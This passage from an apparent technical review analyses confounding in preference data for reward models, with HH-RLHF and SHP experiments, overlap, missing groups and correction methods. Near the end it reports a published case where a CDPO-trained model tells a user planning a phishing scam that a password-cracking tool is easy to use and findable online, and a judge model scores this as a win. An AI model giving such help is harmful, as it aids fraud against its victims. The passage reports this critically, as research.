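The average can also favour an answer that is nobody's first choice. Suppose half the users are doctors who want dense answers, half are laypeople who want plain ones, and a model can give either style or a mixture. Everyone assigns a reward of 0 to the style they want, −0.8 to the mixture and −3.2 to the opposite style. The mixture beats the plain answer in 92% of comparisons by doctors and 31% by laypeople, or 61% overall. By symmetry, it also beats the dense answer 61% of the time. Yet every user would choose their own style over the mixture 69% of the time. The mixture is a fair compromise if the assistant could not have told the two groups apart, but a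 needless one otherwise.

Averaging over the population can also discard expertise. In the earlier example of a technical question, 76% of the people who ask prefer the dense answer but only 27% of the population does, so the average favors the answer laypeople prefer on questions that few of them would ask. Doctors may prefer the dense answer because the plain one leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, an omission a layperson would be unlikely to notice. Averaging the Reddit data in a similar way would mean scoring an answer about Roman roads partly by the standards of a baking forum.

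A layperson's preference about a dosing question is ambiguous. They could imagine needing the answer themselves or guess what a doctor would want. These two tasks would probably produce different labels, so a developer who wants the population average has to choose one and write it into the instructions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooling people with opposed aims also gives them a reason to vote strategically. In the earlier example, 60% of people rank three responses P, Q, R and 40% rank them Q, R, P. If everyone votes honestly, Q has the highest average win rate, at 70%. If the larger group falsely ranks Q last, Q's average falls to 40% and P comes first with 60%.

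### Hard cases

Following the askers' preference would give the patient who copies a phrase from a hospital letter a dense answer that few laypeople want. The population average happens to favour the plain answer, but the doctor would get that answer too. The preference under an objective works better here, provided that something in the conversation shows who is asking. If nothing does, the assistant can ask, or explain the terms it uses.

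When a locksmith asks how to open a common lock without a key, the preferences of people who ask that question serve the locksmith better than the public's. Suppose most of the askers are locksmiths, hobbyists and people who have locked themselves out, while the public thinks of burglars and would prefer that the assistant refuse. The public is then overlooking good evidence about who is asking. Targeting locksmiths' preferences would give the same answer, but the assistant can't check anyone's trade. Burglars want the instructions too, so the askers' labels don't reflect the risk of misuse. That risk depends on how much the answer adds to what a burglar could easily find elsewhere, which preference data don't measure.

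The third case is a safety tester who writes a request for malware exactly as an attacker would, then marks the refusal as the better response. A real attacker would want the malware, so the tester's label poorly predicts what future senders of this prompt will prefer. But the developer wants the tester's standard to apply to all of them. This is a reason for the reward model to estimate the preference under the safety objective, whoever sends the prompt. Leaving the correlation in gives the same result while testers supply nearly all the labels on such prompts, but the estimate will drift towards compliance if attackers start rating the answers they receive.

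A developer could use a different estimand for each kind of prompt, but would still have to decide whose wishes count. Two people who accept every figure about the locksmith can disagree about what the assistant should do, because one gives more weight to the asker and the other to homeowners. A wrong guess about intent can do less harm if the assistant has better responses to choose from. With GPT-5, for example, OpenAI moved from an approach centred on refusals to training that aims for the most helpful answer within safety constraints, though someone still has to set those constraints.

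### Restricting the question to where objectives overlap

A developer can also limit the analysis to prompts that a reasonable number of people with each objective have judged. *Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006) developed this approach for comparing treated and untreated people. It relies on the propensity score e, the probability of treatment given a person's recorded features. For preference data, e can be the share of safety judges among those who judge prompts with given features, and the developer estimates the gap between the two groups' preferences on the same prompts.

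If labels are equally variable in both groups, the variance of the estimated gap for a fixed number of comparisons is proportional to

1 / [e(1 − e)].

This is 4 when e is 0.5, about 11 when e is 0.9, and about 101 when e is 0.99. Suppose half the comparisons concern computer security, with e = 0.5, and half concern overt attacks, with e = 0.99. Dropping the attack comparisons halves the data but reduces the variance of the estimated average gap by a factor of about 6.6. The estimate then applies only to security questions.

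Crump and colleagues show that dropping everyone with a propensity score outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 is close to the most precise choice for a wide range of distributions. The rule doesn't use outcomes, so a researcher can't use it to select people who give the result they want. In a well-known dataset on job training, where the comparison group had very different past earnings from the trainees, their method kept only 312 of 2,675 people. They argue that a precise estimate for some people can be more useful than a very imprecise one for everyone, especially if the question is whether a treatment harms anyone. They add that researchers can report both.

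Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) warn that such estimates may not represent the population policymakers care about. In preference data, the rule would tend to keep ambiguous prompts, such as the firework question, where knowing how the two objectives differ is useful. It would drop the overt attacks, although a developer also needs to know how people who care about helpfulness would judge those. With only two types of prompt and a matching rate of 0.95, every example would fall outside the range and be dropped.

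Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026) object in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* that changing the estimand changes the causal question. They also remove the direct influence of extreme observations, but they keep the original question by using a fitted curve to estimate what those observations would have contributed. In a study of Medicaid expansion and mortality, this narrowed the confidence bands from about 68 deaths per 100,000 people to about 17. The correction relies on data close to the extremes, so it can't fill in a combination of objective and prompt that never occurs.

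An economist can limit a result to 312 people, but a developer who narrows the estimand in the same way still has an assistant that receives prompts of every kind.

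## Measured failures on missing combinations and missing groups

HH-RLHF contains no judgements of red-teaming prompts by people who were asked to value helpfulness, so the original dataset can't be used to test how well a reward model predicts such judgements. Siththaranjan and colleagues added synthetic labels, so every comparison in their extended version has two verdicts, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to set the matching rate ρ and to test reward models on mismatched examples.

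### Prompts paired with the other objective

The six training sets contain 30,000 comparisons each, with ρ ranging from 0.5 to 1.0. In every set, half of the labels follow the helpfulness objective and half follow the harmlessness objective. At ρ = 0.5, 15,000 examples are mismatched. For example, one could be a request for a bank robbery plan with a label that favors the more helpful response. At ρ = 1.0, no examples are mismatched, as in the original data.

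In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's simplest reward model, called Base, Llama-3-8B, an open language model with frozen weights, turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small three-layer network takes this list, plus a number that gives the objective, and outputs a reward. The network doesn't receive the prompt type but can easily infer it from the text. They trained the network for up to ten passes through the data, kept the version that scored best on 6,000 validation examples with the same ρ as the training set, and tested it on the remaining examples. They repeated this with five random seeds.

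| ρ | Mismatched training examples | Accuracy on mismatched examples | Accuracy on matched examples | Accuracy on the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15,000 | 60.0% | 60.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.6 | 12,000 | 59.6% | 61.3% | 60.6% |
| 0.7 | 9,000 | 58.4% | 62.5% | 61.3% |
| 0.8 | 6,000 | 56.7% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 0.9 | 3,000 | 55.9% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 54.9% | 64.1% | 64.1% |

The last column averages the two accuracies before it, weighted by ρ. It is roughly the accuracy a developer would measure on held-out data, which is the usual way to check a reward model. This average rises steadily from 60.5% to 64.1%, while accuracy on mismatched examples falls by 5.1 points. Held-out data has the same mix as the training data, so it contains few mismatched examples, and none at ρ = 1.0. The validation set has the same weakness, so it favours versions of the model that do well on matched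 examples.

Accuracy on the training examples doesn't reveal this failure either. At ρ = 0.9, the model got 73.7% of the mismatched training examples right, about the same as at ρ = 0.5. It had fitted those 3,000 examples but learned little that carried over to new ones. Including them in training raised its accuracy on new mismatched examples by only one point.

At ρ = 0.5 the two accuracies are within a point of each other, so mismatched examples are not inherently much harder. As ρ rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the model mostly gets better at one kind of example and worse at the other, so accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of both would fall only from 60.5% to 59.5%. Even at ρ = 1.0 the model does slightly better than guessing on mismatched examples, perhaps because the two objectives often favour the same response. In those cases, a model that judged every red-teaming prompt by harmlessness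 would still be right about helpfulness.

The model received the objective behind every label as an input, so this test mainly measures the effect of poor overlap. An unobserved confounder would probably do more damage. A pooled reward model gives each response the same reward regardless of who is judging, so when two objectives favour different responses, it must be wrong about one of them. If it were right for the matched objective in 64% of such cases, it would be right for the mismatched one in only 36%.

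The results are also weak evidence of how large the loss would be in practice. The labels for mismatched examples are synthetic, so accuracy on them measures agreement with a labelling procedure, not with people. Guessing would give 50%, so a model that scores between 55% and 64% has learned only a little about either objective. A stronger reward model with all its weights trained might lose more or less. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar didn't fine-tune a policy on any of these rewards. The failure at ρ = 1.0 doesn't seem peculiar to the Base model, though, since two designs meant to reduce it also stayed below 55% there.

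### Features that rise and fall together

A similar failure can occur with a single judge who has one fixed objective if two features of the responses are correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show this with UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored from 0 to 5 on several qualities, including truthfulness and instruction-following. The reward is the weighted sum described earlier, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. The reward model did not receive either score.

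Only contested pairs, where each response is better in one respect, show which quality matters more. Suppose response A scores 5 for truthfulness and 2 for instruction-following, while B scores 3 and 4. The experiment weights truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, so B wins by 3.75 to 2.75. If the weights were swapped, A would win by 4.25 to 3.25. But if A scored 5 and 4 while B scored 3 and 2, A would win whatever the weights, so the label would give no information about them.

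If the differences in the two scores follow a normal distribution with equal variances, the share of contested pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(correlation) / π.

The share of contested pairs falls from half when there is no correlation to zero when the correlation is perfect. At a correlation of 0.9, arcsin(0.9) is about 1.12, so the share is about 0.5 − 1.12/π = 0.14. The researchers built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, each with a different correlation. They trained reward models on each set as before, using Llama-3-8B with three random seeds. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and separately on contested pairs alone. The counts below are approximate because they come from the formula.

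| Correlation in training | Contested training pairs | Accuracy at the same correlation | Accuracy on contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,500 (50%) | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 6,050 (40%) | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 4,430 (30%) | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 2,150 (14%) | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Contested pairs are harder even for the model trained without any correlation, probably because the advantages of the two responses partly cancel and leave a smaller gap in reward. The effect of the correlation is therefore the fall from 64.5% to 57.8% within the last column. This effect again barely shows on the ordinary test. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so a developer who used it unmodified would be close to the conditions in the third row.

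The experiment has no confounding, because there is only one reward function and nobody chooses a prompt. Every combination of scores can occur, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect that unlimited data would solve the problem. The experiment shows that a shortage of informative examples is enough to make a reward model unreliable, even when the labels have almost no noise. In HH-RLHF, mismatched examples play the same role as contested pairs and make up a fraction 1 − ρ of the data.

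### Three ways for a group to be missing

Researchers often say that a group is missing from preference data in any of three situations: the group is absent from the raters, it is present but never sees some kinds of prompt, or it sees every kind of prompt but is outvoted. In the example with risky prompts, helpfulness judges prefer compliance 90% of the time and safety judges prefer it 10% of the time. The table shows what a pooled reward model would learn about risky prompts in each situation, and what it would learn if the same raters received prompts at random.

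| Who judges | Share preferring compliance on risky prompts | Share after a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Only safety judges | 10% | 10% |
| Equal numbers of both, but only safety judges see risky prompts | 10% | 50% |
| Both see every kind of prompt, and 80% are safety judges | 26% | 26% |

Only the middle row involves confounding, because it is the only one where the judges' objective affects which prompts they see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this situation at ρ = 1.0, though with every judge's objective recorded.

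When a group is absent, assigning prompts at random can't help, and the developer has to recruit new people. An outvoted group is the easiest to help because its members have already judged every kind of prompt. The developer can find their 90% by separating the labels by objective.

The first two situations give the same figure for risky prompts. A developer could tell them apart by looking at ordinary prompts. There, the share preferring compliance would be 10% if there were no helpfulness judges and 90% if they supplied all the labels. Real datasets can combine all three problems, which is one reason a low score for a group of users seldom reveals its cause.

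### Letting one group choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to estimate how other people fare when one group chooses the model. They drew 100 people at random from a representative sample of the US or UK, found which of the 21 language models those people rated highest on average, and assumed that everyone had to use it. They repeated the draw many times, then did the same with samples of only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over. They measured other people's welfare by the average rating those people gave the chosen model and by how often those people rated it best among the models on their screen.

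Sampling from one group tended to lower the welfare of people outside it. When American men chose, results for the whole US population were worse than when a mixed sample chose, in that the mixed sample was at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare. White participants' choices seemed to serve the US population as a whole better than those of a mixed sample of the same size, but non-white people were worse off.

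Even a perfectly representative panel can't find a model that suits everyone. By the second measure, the best model for the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they were shown up to four models. Samples of 10 or 20 people were also more likely than larger ones to pick a poor model by chance.

One group's ratings are missing here, but the study doesn't separate that group's tastes from its topics. Men and women each rated answers to their own prompts, so a difference in topics could affect the result, as in the earlier example about aliens. The study also compares finished models from 2023 and trains no reward model. It is evidence that the choice of raters matters, but an unknown part of the effect comes from what the raters asked.

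### People the model has never seen

A reward model may have to predict the preferences of someone who gave no training labels. Barreto and colleagues show why more labels from the same raters are a poor substitute for new raters. For a fixed rule that predicts preferences, they bound the difference between its average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population. With m raters who each give n labels, the difference is at most

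[g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))] / 3m,

with probability 1 − δ, where g = ln(2/δ). W is the average variance of the loss within one rater's judgements, and B is the variance of the average loss between raters. Since n divides only W, extra labels from the same people do nothing about B.

In an invented example, losses lie between 0 and 1, W = 0.04, B = 0.01, and the bound holds with 95% probability. With 10,000 raters who give one label each, the bound is about 0.006. With 100 raters who give 100 labels each, it is about 0.043, and more labels from the same 100 raters could only lower it to about 0.042.

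The result assumes that the raters are a random sample of the target population, so it doesn't cover a group that the developer left out. It also averages over the prompts that each person would normally see. In HH-RLHF, that average contains no mismatched examples, so a reward model could have a loss near zero over the whole population and still fail on mismatched examples. Collecting one label per rater minimises the bound, but then no one can compare how the same person judges different kinds of prompt.

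Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, tested a method that predicts a person's next choice from a few earlier ones, without further training. In a simulation, they drew the training population's reward functions from two clusters and then introduced people from a third. A simple transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, predicted choices with 93.6% accuracy for people from the familiar clusters and 78.3% for people from the new one. The accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, fell from 92.5% to 69.4%.

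The loss was smaller in data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. Given 16 of a person's choices, GPT-2 was right 67.5% of the time for people from familiar groups and 63.1% of the time for people from a held-out group. Adding the time people took to decide raised those figures to 71.0% and 70.5%. Quick choices tend to indicate strong preferences, so response time adds information about how strong a preference is.

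Sun and colleagues prove that their simplified transformer can't always adapt to new people from choices alone, even with unlimited data. They attribute this to a limit of binary labels, which seems too strong, because under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, enough varied choices by one person do identify that person's reward differences. The proof concerns a model that must convert a summary of the choices into a reward function by one fixed linear rule.

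In both the theory and the simulation, the options offered don't depend on who is choosing, so the fall in accuracy comes from unfamiliar preferences and not from prompt choice. Of these results, this one isolates the effect of an absent group most clearly, although its evidence from real people concerns snacks, not written answers.

### Minorities who are present but outvoted

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) examines groups that are present in the training data but small. It simulates users in two datasets. In Personal-LLM, each of 100 users weighs the scores of ten existing reward models differently, and the minority is the 15% whose choices the other users would least often share. In DSP, each of 500 users wants answers in one of five styles. Of these users, 60% want an academic style, 25% want a business style, and 5% want each of the other three.

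| Reward model | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO, personalised | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF, personalised | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

In DSP, the pooled model does much worse than guessing for the minority, because it has learned the majority's style and applies it to people who usually want something else. Its overall accuracy is still 71.7%, because 85% of the users belong to the majority. Personalisation doesn't guarantee an improvement. GPO, which adapts to each user from examples of their choices, did even worse than the pooled model for the Personal-LLM minority. P-RLHF, which learns a separate list of numbers to represent each user, did much better.

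PAFO starts from a personalised model trained on everyone and fine-tunes a copy on each minority group. It then trains a single model to match, for each comparison, the reward difference given by the copy that specialises in that user's group. The specialists alone would not be enough, because in DSP, training only on minority data raised accuracy for the minority to 82.7% but cut it to 49.4% for the majority.

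These users write no prompts, so confounding can't explain the gap between majority and minority. The recovery from 31.5% to 74.5% shows that the dataset contained what a model needed to predict the minority's choices. When a group never sees certain prompts, the dataset lacks this information. Zhao and colleagues' task is easier than it would be with real people, because a simulated DSP user always prefers the same style.

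Reward models already in use also fit some groups better than others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score the possible answers to opinion survey questions and compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the US. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the South and people with less formal education best.

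Every group answered the same questions, so differences in what people ask can't affect the comparison itself. Those differences may have affected the models' training data, but some groups may also have been missing from that data or outvoted in it, and the survey can't distinguish these causes. Three of the seven models come from the same project, OpenAssistant, which could explain some of the agreement between them.

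### Benchmarks of varied preferences

On two recent benchmarks, reward models handle varied preferences poorly, but neither benchmark measures the effect of users choosing their own prompts. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) started with 1,097 tasks and had language models write four answers to each in different styles. A language model then wrote a prompt for each answer that made that answer the most suitable of the four. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery goes with a short, formal answer, while a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop goes with a long, casual one.

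The best of 24 reward models chose correctly between two answers 70% of the time. The best score for picking the right answer out of four was 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. The model that did best on pairs gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt only 58% of the time.

In *RMGAP*, each prompt specifies the kind of answer wanted, so a good reward model should rank answers differently depending on the prompt. This interaction between prompt and style is real, whereas the one a model learns when doctors happen to write most of the technical questions is spurious. The benchmark has no users, so no group of users is missing either. Its results do suggest that many reward models handle explicit requests badly. Such a model would have trouble helping a patient who quotes a phrase from a hospital letter and then asks for plain words.

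*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from real users' questions and a list of the points each user wanted an answer to cover. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them. The best reward model reached 75.9% accuracy in its strongest subject area. By default, though, the reward models received no information about the user beyond the question, so the test partly measures how well they predict what a typical person would want.

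The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general. Human judges rated them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with about 4.9 for the chosen answers. This difference may have helped the models. Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions directly to the input. It recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another model first used those questions to infer what the user wanted covered.

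Each user contributes one question, so the benchmark has no data on how someone would judge answers to a question that another kind of person asked. It doesn't isolate the effect of prompt choice, so a low score could equally come from unfamiliar tastes or from a lack of information about the user.

### How a reward error reaches the policy

All of these accuracies describe reward models, but users only see the policy. Under the training objective described earlier, with its penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, the best policy satisfies

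π(comply) / π(refuse) = [π₀(comply) / π₀(refuse)] × exp(reward difference / β).

Suppose π₀ complies with the firework question half the time. At ρ = 0.9, the pooled reward model scores compliance 1.52 below refusal. With β = 1, the odds of compliance become exp(−1.52) = 0.22, so the policy complies 18% of the time, the same as the share of past judges who preferred compliance. With β = 0.5, the odds fall to exp(−3.04) = 0.05, and it complies about 5% of the time. With β = 0.1, it complies about once in four million attempts.

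A policy trained on the helpfulness judges' own reward difference of +2.20 would comply 99% of the time at β = 0.5. Someone who shares these judges' preferences and is planning a July 4th display would get an answer almost every time from this policy and almost never from the other. The same applies to DPO.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Suppose the model complies 90% of the time, and every refusal gets a slightly higher reward than every compliant answer. With 16 samples, the user gets a compliant answer only if all 16 comply, which happens 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19% of the time. Only the order of the rewards matters, so an error of 0.01 that ranks refusals first does as much harm as an error of 10.

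Some reward errors don't make the policy's answers worse. If the reward model overrates the best answer, the policy will give that answer more often, which may do no harm. If a policy already answers the patient with the hospital letter only in dense language, a reward for dense language changes little. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is therefore an imperfect guide to what a policy will do.

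Ma and colleagues tested how well the benchmark predicts a reward model's performance in use. They used six reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from a small language model, and to fine-tune that model with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger language model then judged the answers against each user's list of points. The reward models' benchmark ranking correlated at 0.26 with their ranking by the quality of the selected answers, and at 0.37 with their ranking by the quality of the fine-tuned models.

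Two earlier sets of personalised comparisons did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts a policy's quality well, but with only six models, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance. They also didn't vary who wrote the prompts. We therefore can't yet use the 5.1-point loss on mismatched examples in HH-RLHF to estimate how many users would get a worse answer.

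## Corrections made during training

As the matching rate ρ rose from 0.5 to 1.0, the Base reward model's accuracy on mismatched examples fell by 5.1 points. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried to reduce that drop without new data by changing the network and its training loss. Other researchers average the labels over objectives, reweight them, or strip misleading features from the text. These corrections can make better use of any mismatched examples in a dataset, but if there are none, they rely on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

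### Separate outputs and an adversary

The Base model receives the objective as a single number, next to the thousands of numbers that describe the text. The Multihead model handles the two separately. A shared network g converts the prompt and response into a representation ẑ of 512 numbers, and each objective c has its own small network f_c, called a head, that converts ẑ into a reward:

r(x, y, c) = f_c(ẑ), where ẑ = g(x, y).

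Training on a helpfulness label updates the shared network and the helpfulness head but not the harmlessness head. The idea is that a text has the same features whoever reads it, but people with different objectives value those features differently. In the medical example, the shared network could measure how much jargon an answer contains. The doctors' head could reward jargon, and the laypeople's head could penalise it.

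The shared network can still pick up the link between prompts and objectives. The Adversarial model therefore adds a network h, the adversary, which predicts the judge's objective C from ẑ. (The training records don't include the prompt type, so C stands in for it.) Training looks for the solution to

min over g, f₀, f₁ and max over h of: L_reward − λ L_adversary.

L_reward is the usual loss on the preference labels. L_adversary measures the adversary's error in predicting C, and λ, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set to 1, weights that error. The error is subtracted, so the adversary maximises the expression by predicting C as well as it can. The shared network minimises the expression, so it has to predict the labels while making C hard to predict.

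A gradient reversal layer between ẑ and the adversary achieves both in one pass. The layer passes ẑ forward unchanged but flips the sign of the corrections sent back through the network during training, so a correction that would have made ẑ more informative about C makes it less informative.

The pressure to hide the prompt type depends on ρ. At ρ = 0.9, an adversary that can read the type predicts C correctly 90% of the time, with an average cross-entropy of 0.325. An adversary with no information has a cross-entropy of 0.693, so the shared network gains 0.368 by hiding the type completely. The gain is 0.693 at ρ = 1.0 and zero at ρ = 0.5, where the type carries no information about C.

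The table shows accuracy on new examples.

| ρ | Mismatched: Base | Mismatched: Multihead | Mismatched: Adversarial | Matched: Base | Matched: Multihead | Matched: Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

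Separate heads mostly help when the correlation is weak. On mismatched examples, Multihead's lead over Base shrinks from 2.9 points at ρ = 0.5 to 0.4 at ρ = 0.9, while its lead on matched examples stays near 4 or 5 points. Multihead seems to use the objective better in general but to add little protection against a strong correlation.

The adversary offers some protection. At ρ = 0.9, the Adversarial model is about as accurate on mismatched examples as Multihead is at ρ = 0.8, although it trained on half as many of them (3,000 instead of 6,000). But it is still 4.8 points less accurate than it is at ρ = 0.5.

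### Why the adversary helps at 0.5 and fails at 1.0

At ρ = 0.5, the adversary improves accuracy on mismatched examples by 0.8 points, even though there is no correlation to remove. This may be because it reduces overfitting in general. The network sees the same 30,000 comparisons up to ten times, so the adversary can memorise which objective went with which text, and the network must then discard details specific to individual examples to hide C. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar didn't run the obvious control of giving the adversary randomly shuffled objectives. If this general benefit is the same at every ρ, about 1.8 of the 2.6 points gained at ρ = 0.9 come from weakening the correlation.

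At ρ = 1.0, the helpfulness head is never trained on labels for red-teaming prompts, so the labels don't determine what it should output there. Adversarial training replaces the missing labels with an assumption. If ẑ contains no trace of the prompt type, the helpfulness head has to apply the same rule to both kinds of prompt, which is right only if the objective matters and the prompt doesn't. The assumption didn't help in this experiment, where the Adversarial model scored 53.5%. ẑ may still have revealed the prompt type, or training may have removed something the helpfulness head needed. Training a new classifier to predict the prompt type from ẑ would help distinguish these explanations, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report no such test.

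Ordinary validation would also mislead a developer. At ρ = 1.0, the Adversarial model beats Base by 4.3 points on held-out data with the same mix, but Base is more accurate on mismatched examples.

### Whether the adversary erases too much

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that prompt features rarely have a purely additive effect on the reward, so a reward model can't leave them out. But their adversary pushes the model to discard information about the prompt type. If the type affects preferences, this conflicts with their aim of keeping every feature that does.

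Suppose, in the earlier example of summaries and stories, that everyone prefers the shorter summary 80% of the time and the shorter story 20% of the time. Group A writes 90% of the summary requests, group B writes 90% of the story requests, and the groups are equally large. If the adversary removes the task from ẑ, each head can learn only one value for brevity. Group A's head learns that its members prefer the shorter response 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and applies that figure to their stories, even though they prefer the shorter story only 20% of the time. The model treats the two groups as having opposite preferences when their preferences are identical. An unmodified Multihead model could have learned the correct preferences from the 10% of examples in which group A requested stories or group B requested summaries.

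This mistake would lower the training loss. Discarding information about the task raises the preference loss by about 0.07 per comparison, but hiding that information from the adversary lowers the total loss by 0.37 at λ = 1. A smaller λ would reduce this incentive, but a developer needs mismatched examples to find out which value works.

Accuracy on matched examples can't reveal the damage done by removing the prompt type from ẑ, because at ρ = 1.0 the choice of head already identifies the type. The results at 0.8 and 0.9 suggest that in HH-RLHF the adversary removes more harmful than useful information. The balance could easily be different in a dataset where the task changes what people want.

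### Averaging over objectives

Causal Direct Preference Optimization (CDPO), the method that Le and colleagues propose, aims for the preference of the whole population. Write u for the recorded confounder, which is the worker's task in HH-RLHF and the subreddit in SHP. Back-door adjustment gives

P(L(x; y, y') = 1) = Σ_u P(L = 1 | x, y, y', u) P(u).

For the risky prompts at ρ = 0.9, this is 0.50, where pooling gives 0.18.

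Le and colleagues implement this by modifying DPO. For each record, the algorithm draws several values of u, regardless of the record's own value, and inserts each into the prompt. It then computes the DPO loss for each version, using the same chosen and rejected responses, and averages the losses. In HH-RLHF, each request appears in two versions, once as a helpfulness task and once as a harmlessness task. For SHP, they sample four of the 18 subreddits. Training time grows in proportion to the number of versions.

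They fine-tuned three small models and compared CDPO with DPO and with β-DPO, which adjusts the penalty β for each batch of data and filters out outliers. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model's implied reward is higher for the chosen response. The win rate is how often Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a larger model used as the judge, picks the fine-tuned model's answer over the dataset's chosen response.

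| Dataset and model | Accuracy: DPO | Accuracy: β-DPO | Accuracy: CDPO | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: β-DPO | Win rate: CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.4% | 53.1% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF, TinyLlama-1.1B | 58.2% | 58.6% | 60.2% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 60.2% | 59.0% | 62.9% | 58.2% | 59.9% | 57.5% |
| SHP, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.6% | 54.7% | 64.5% | 52.7% | 53.0% | 54.5% |
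| SHP, TinyLlama-1.1B | 60.5% | 55.9% | 63.7% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| SHP, Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 55.9% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 53.7% | 55.5% |

CDPO has the highest accuracy in all six rows and the highest win rate in five. For the largest model on HH-RLHF, β-DPO has a win rate of 59.9% compared with CDPO's 57.5%, and ordinary DPO also has a higher win rate than CDPO.

Many of these gaps are small given the size of the test. Every accuracy is a whole multiple of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 comparisons and a standard error of about 3 points. If so, CDPO's advantage over DPO is 2, 5 and 7 comparisons on HH-RLHF and 8 to 15 on SHP. The win rates on SHP also depend heavily on the judge. For the 3B model, CDPO leads DPO by half a point when Qwen judges and by 14 points when Mistral-7B does.

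### Does CDPO remove the confounding?

The adjustment formula needs a preference for every value of u. Le and colleagues assume that they have recorded every confounder, but they don't state this requirement, known as overlap, in their theorem. In HH-RLHF, the task fixes the prompt type, so the data contain no preferences for estimating the helpfulness term for a red-teaming prompt. In SHP, each question belongs to one subreddit, so the formula could work only for kinds of question that several subreddits receive.

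The algorithm has a more basic problem, which would remain even with perfect overlap. It copies the observed label to people with another objective instead of estimating what they would have preferred. If a safety judge rejects an answer that complies with a risky request, the algorithm also trains the model to reject that answer when the prompt carries the helpfulness tag. The tag then has no relation to the label, so the model does best by ignoring it. With enough data, it learns that compliance wins 18% of the time under either tag, so averaging over the tags also gives 18%, the same figure that ordinary DPO would have learned.

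The derivation has the same gap. It replaces the logarithm of an average over u with an average of logarithms. These are equal only if the preference is the same for every u, in which case there is no confounding bias to correct. A version closer to the formula would train on each record with its own u and average over u only when making predictions.

The evaluation can't show whether the correction removes confounding, because neither dataset includes a test set with a different mix of judges from the training data. On held-out data with the same mix, removing confounding should, if anything, lower accuracy.

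The accuracy gains therefore probably have another source. Averaging a reward over several versions of a prompt may make it less noisy. On SHP, accuracy stayed between 62.9% and 64.5% whether Le and colleagues sampled two, four or six subreddits. Replacing the subreddit names with irrelevant words would show whether the names contribute anything.

The win rates raise a separate concern because the judge model has to pick the more helpful response even when the request is harmful. In one published example, a user planning a phishing scam asks whether a password-cracking tool is easy to use. CDPO answers that it is and that the user can find one online, and the judge counts this as a win.

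### Weighting the labels

Weighting corrects the mix of judges by counting some labels more than others. Lin and colleagues apply it to ratings of single texts. They weight each rating by the probability that the language model would write the text, divided by the probability that a reader in the experiment received it. If the model writes a text four times as often as it appeared in the experiment, each rating of that text counts four times.

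The same idea applies to judges with different objectives. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons on risky prompts and wants the average preference of a population that is half helpfulness judges and half safety judges. Safety judges supply a share ρ of the labels, so each safety label gets a weight of 0.5 / ρ and each helpfulness label gets 0.5 / (1 − ρ). The last column shows, by a standard approximation, how many equally weighted comparisons would give an equally precise estimate.

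| ρ | Labels from helpfulness judges | Weight of each | Effective number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 5 | 3,600 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 396 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 500 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 0 | Undefined | None |

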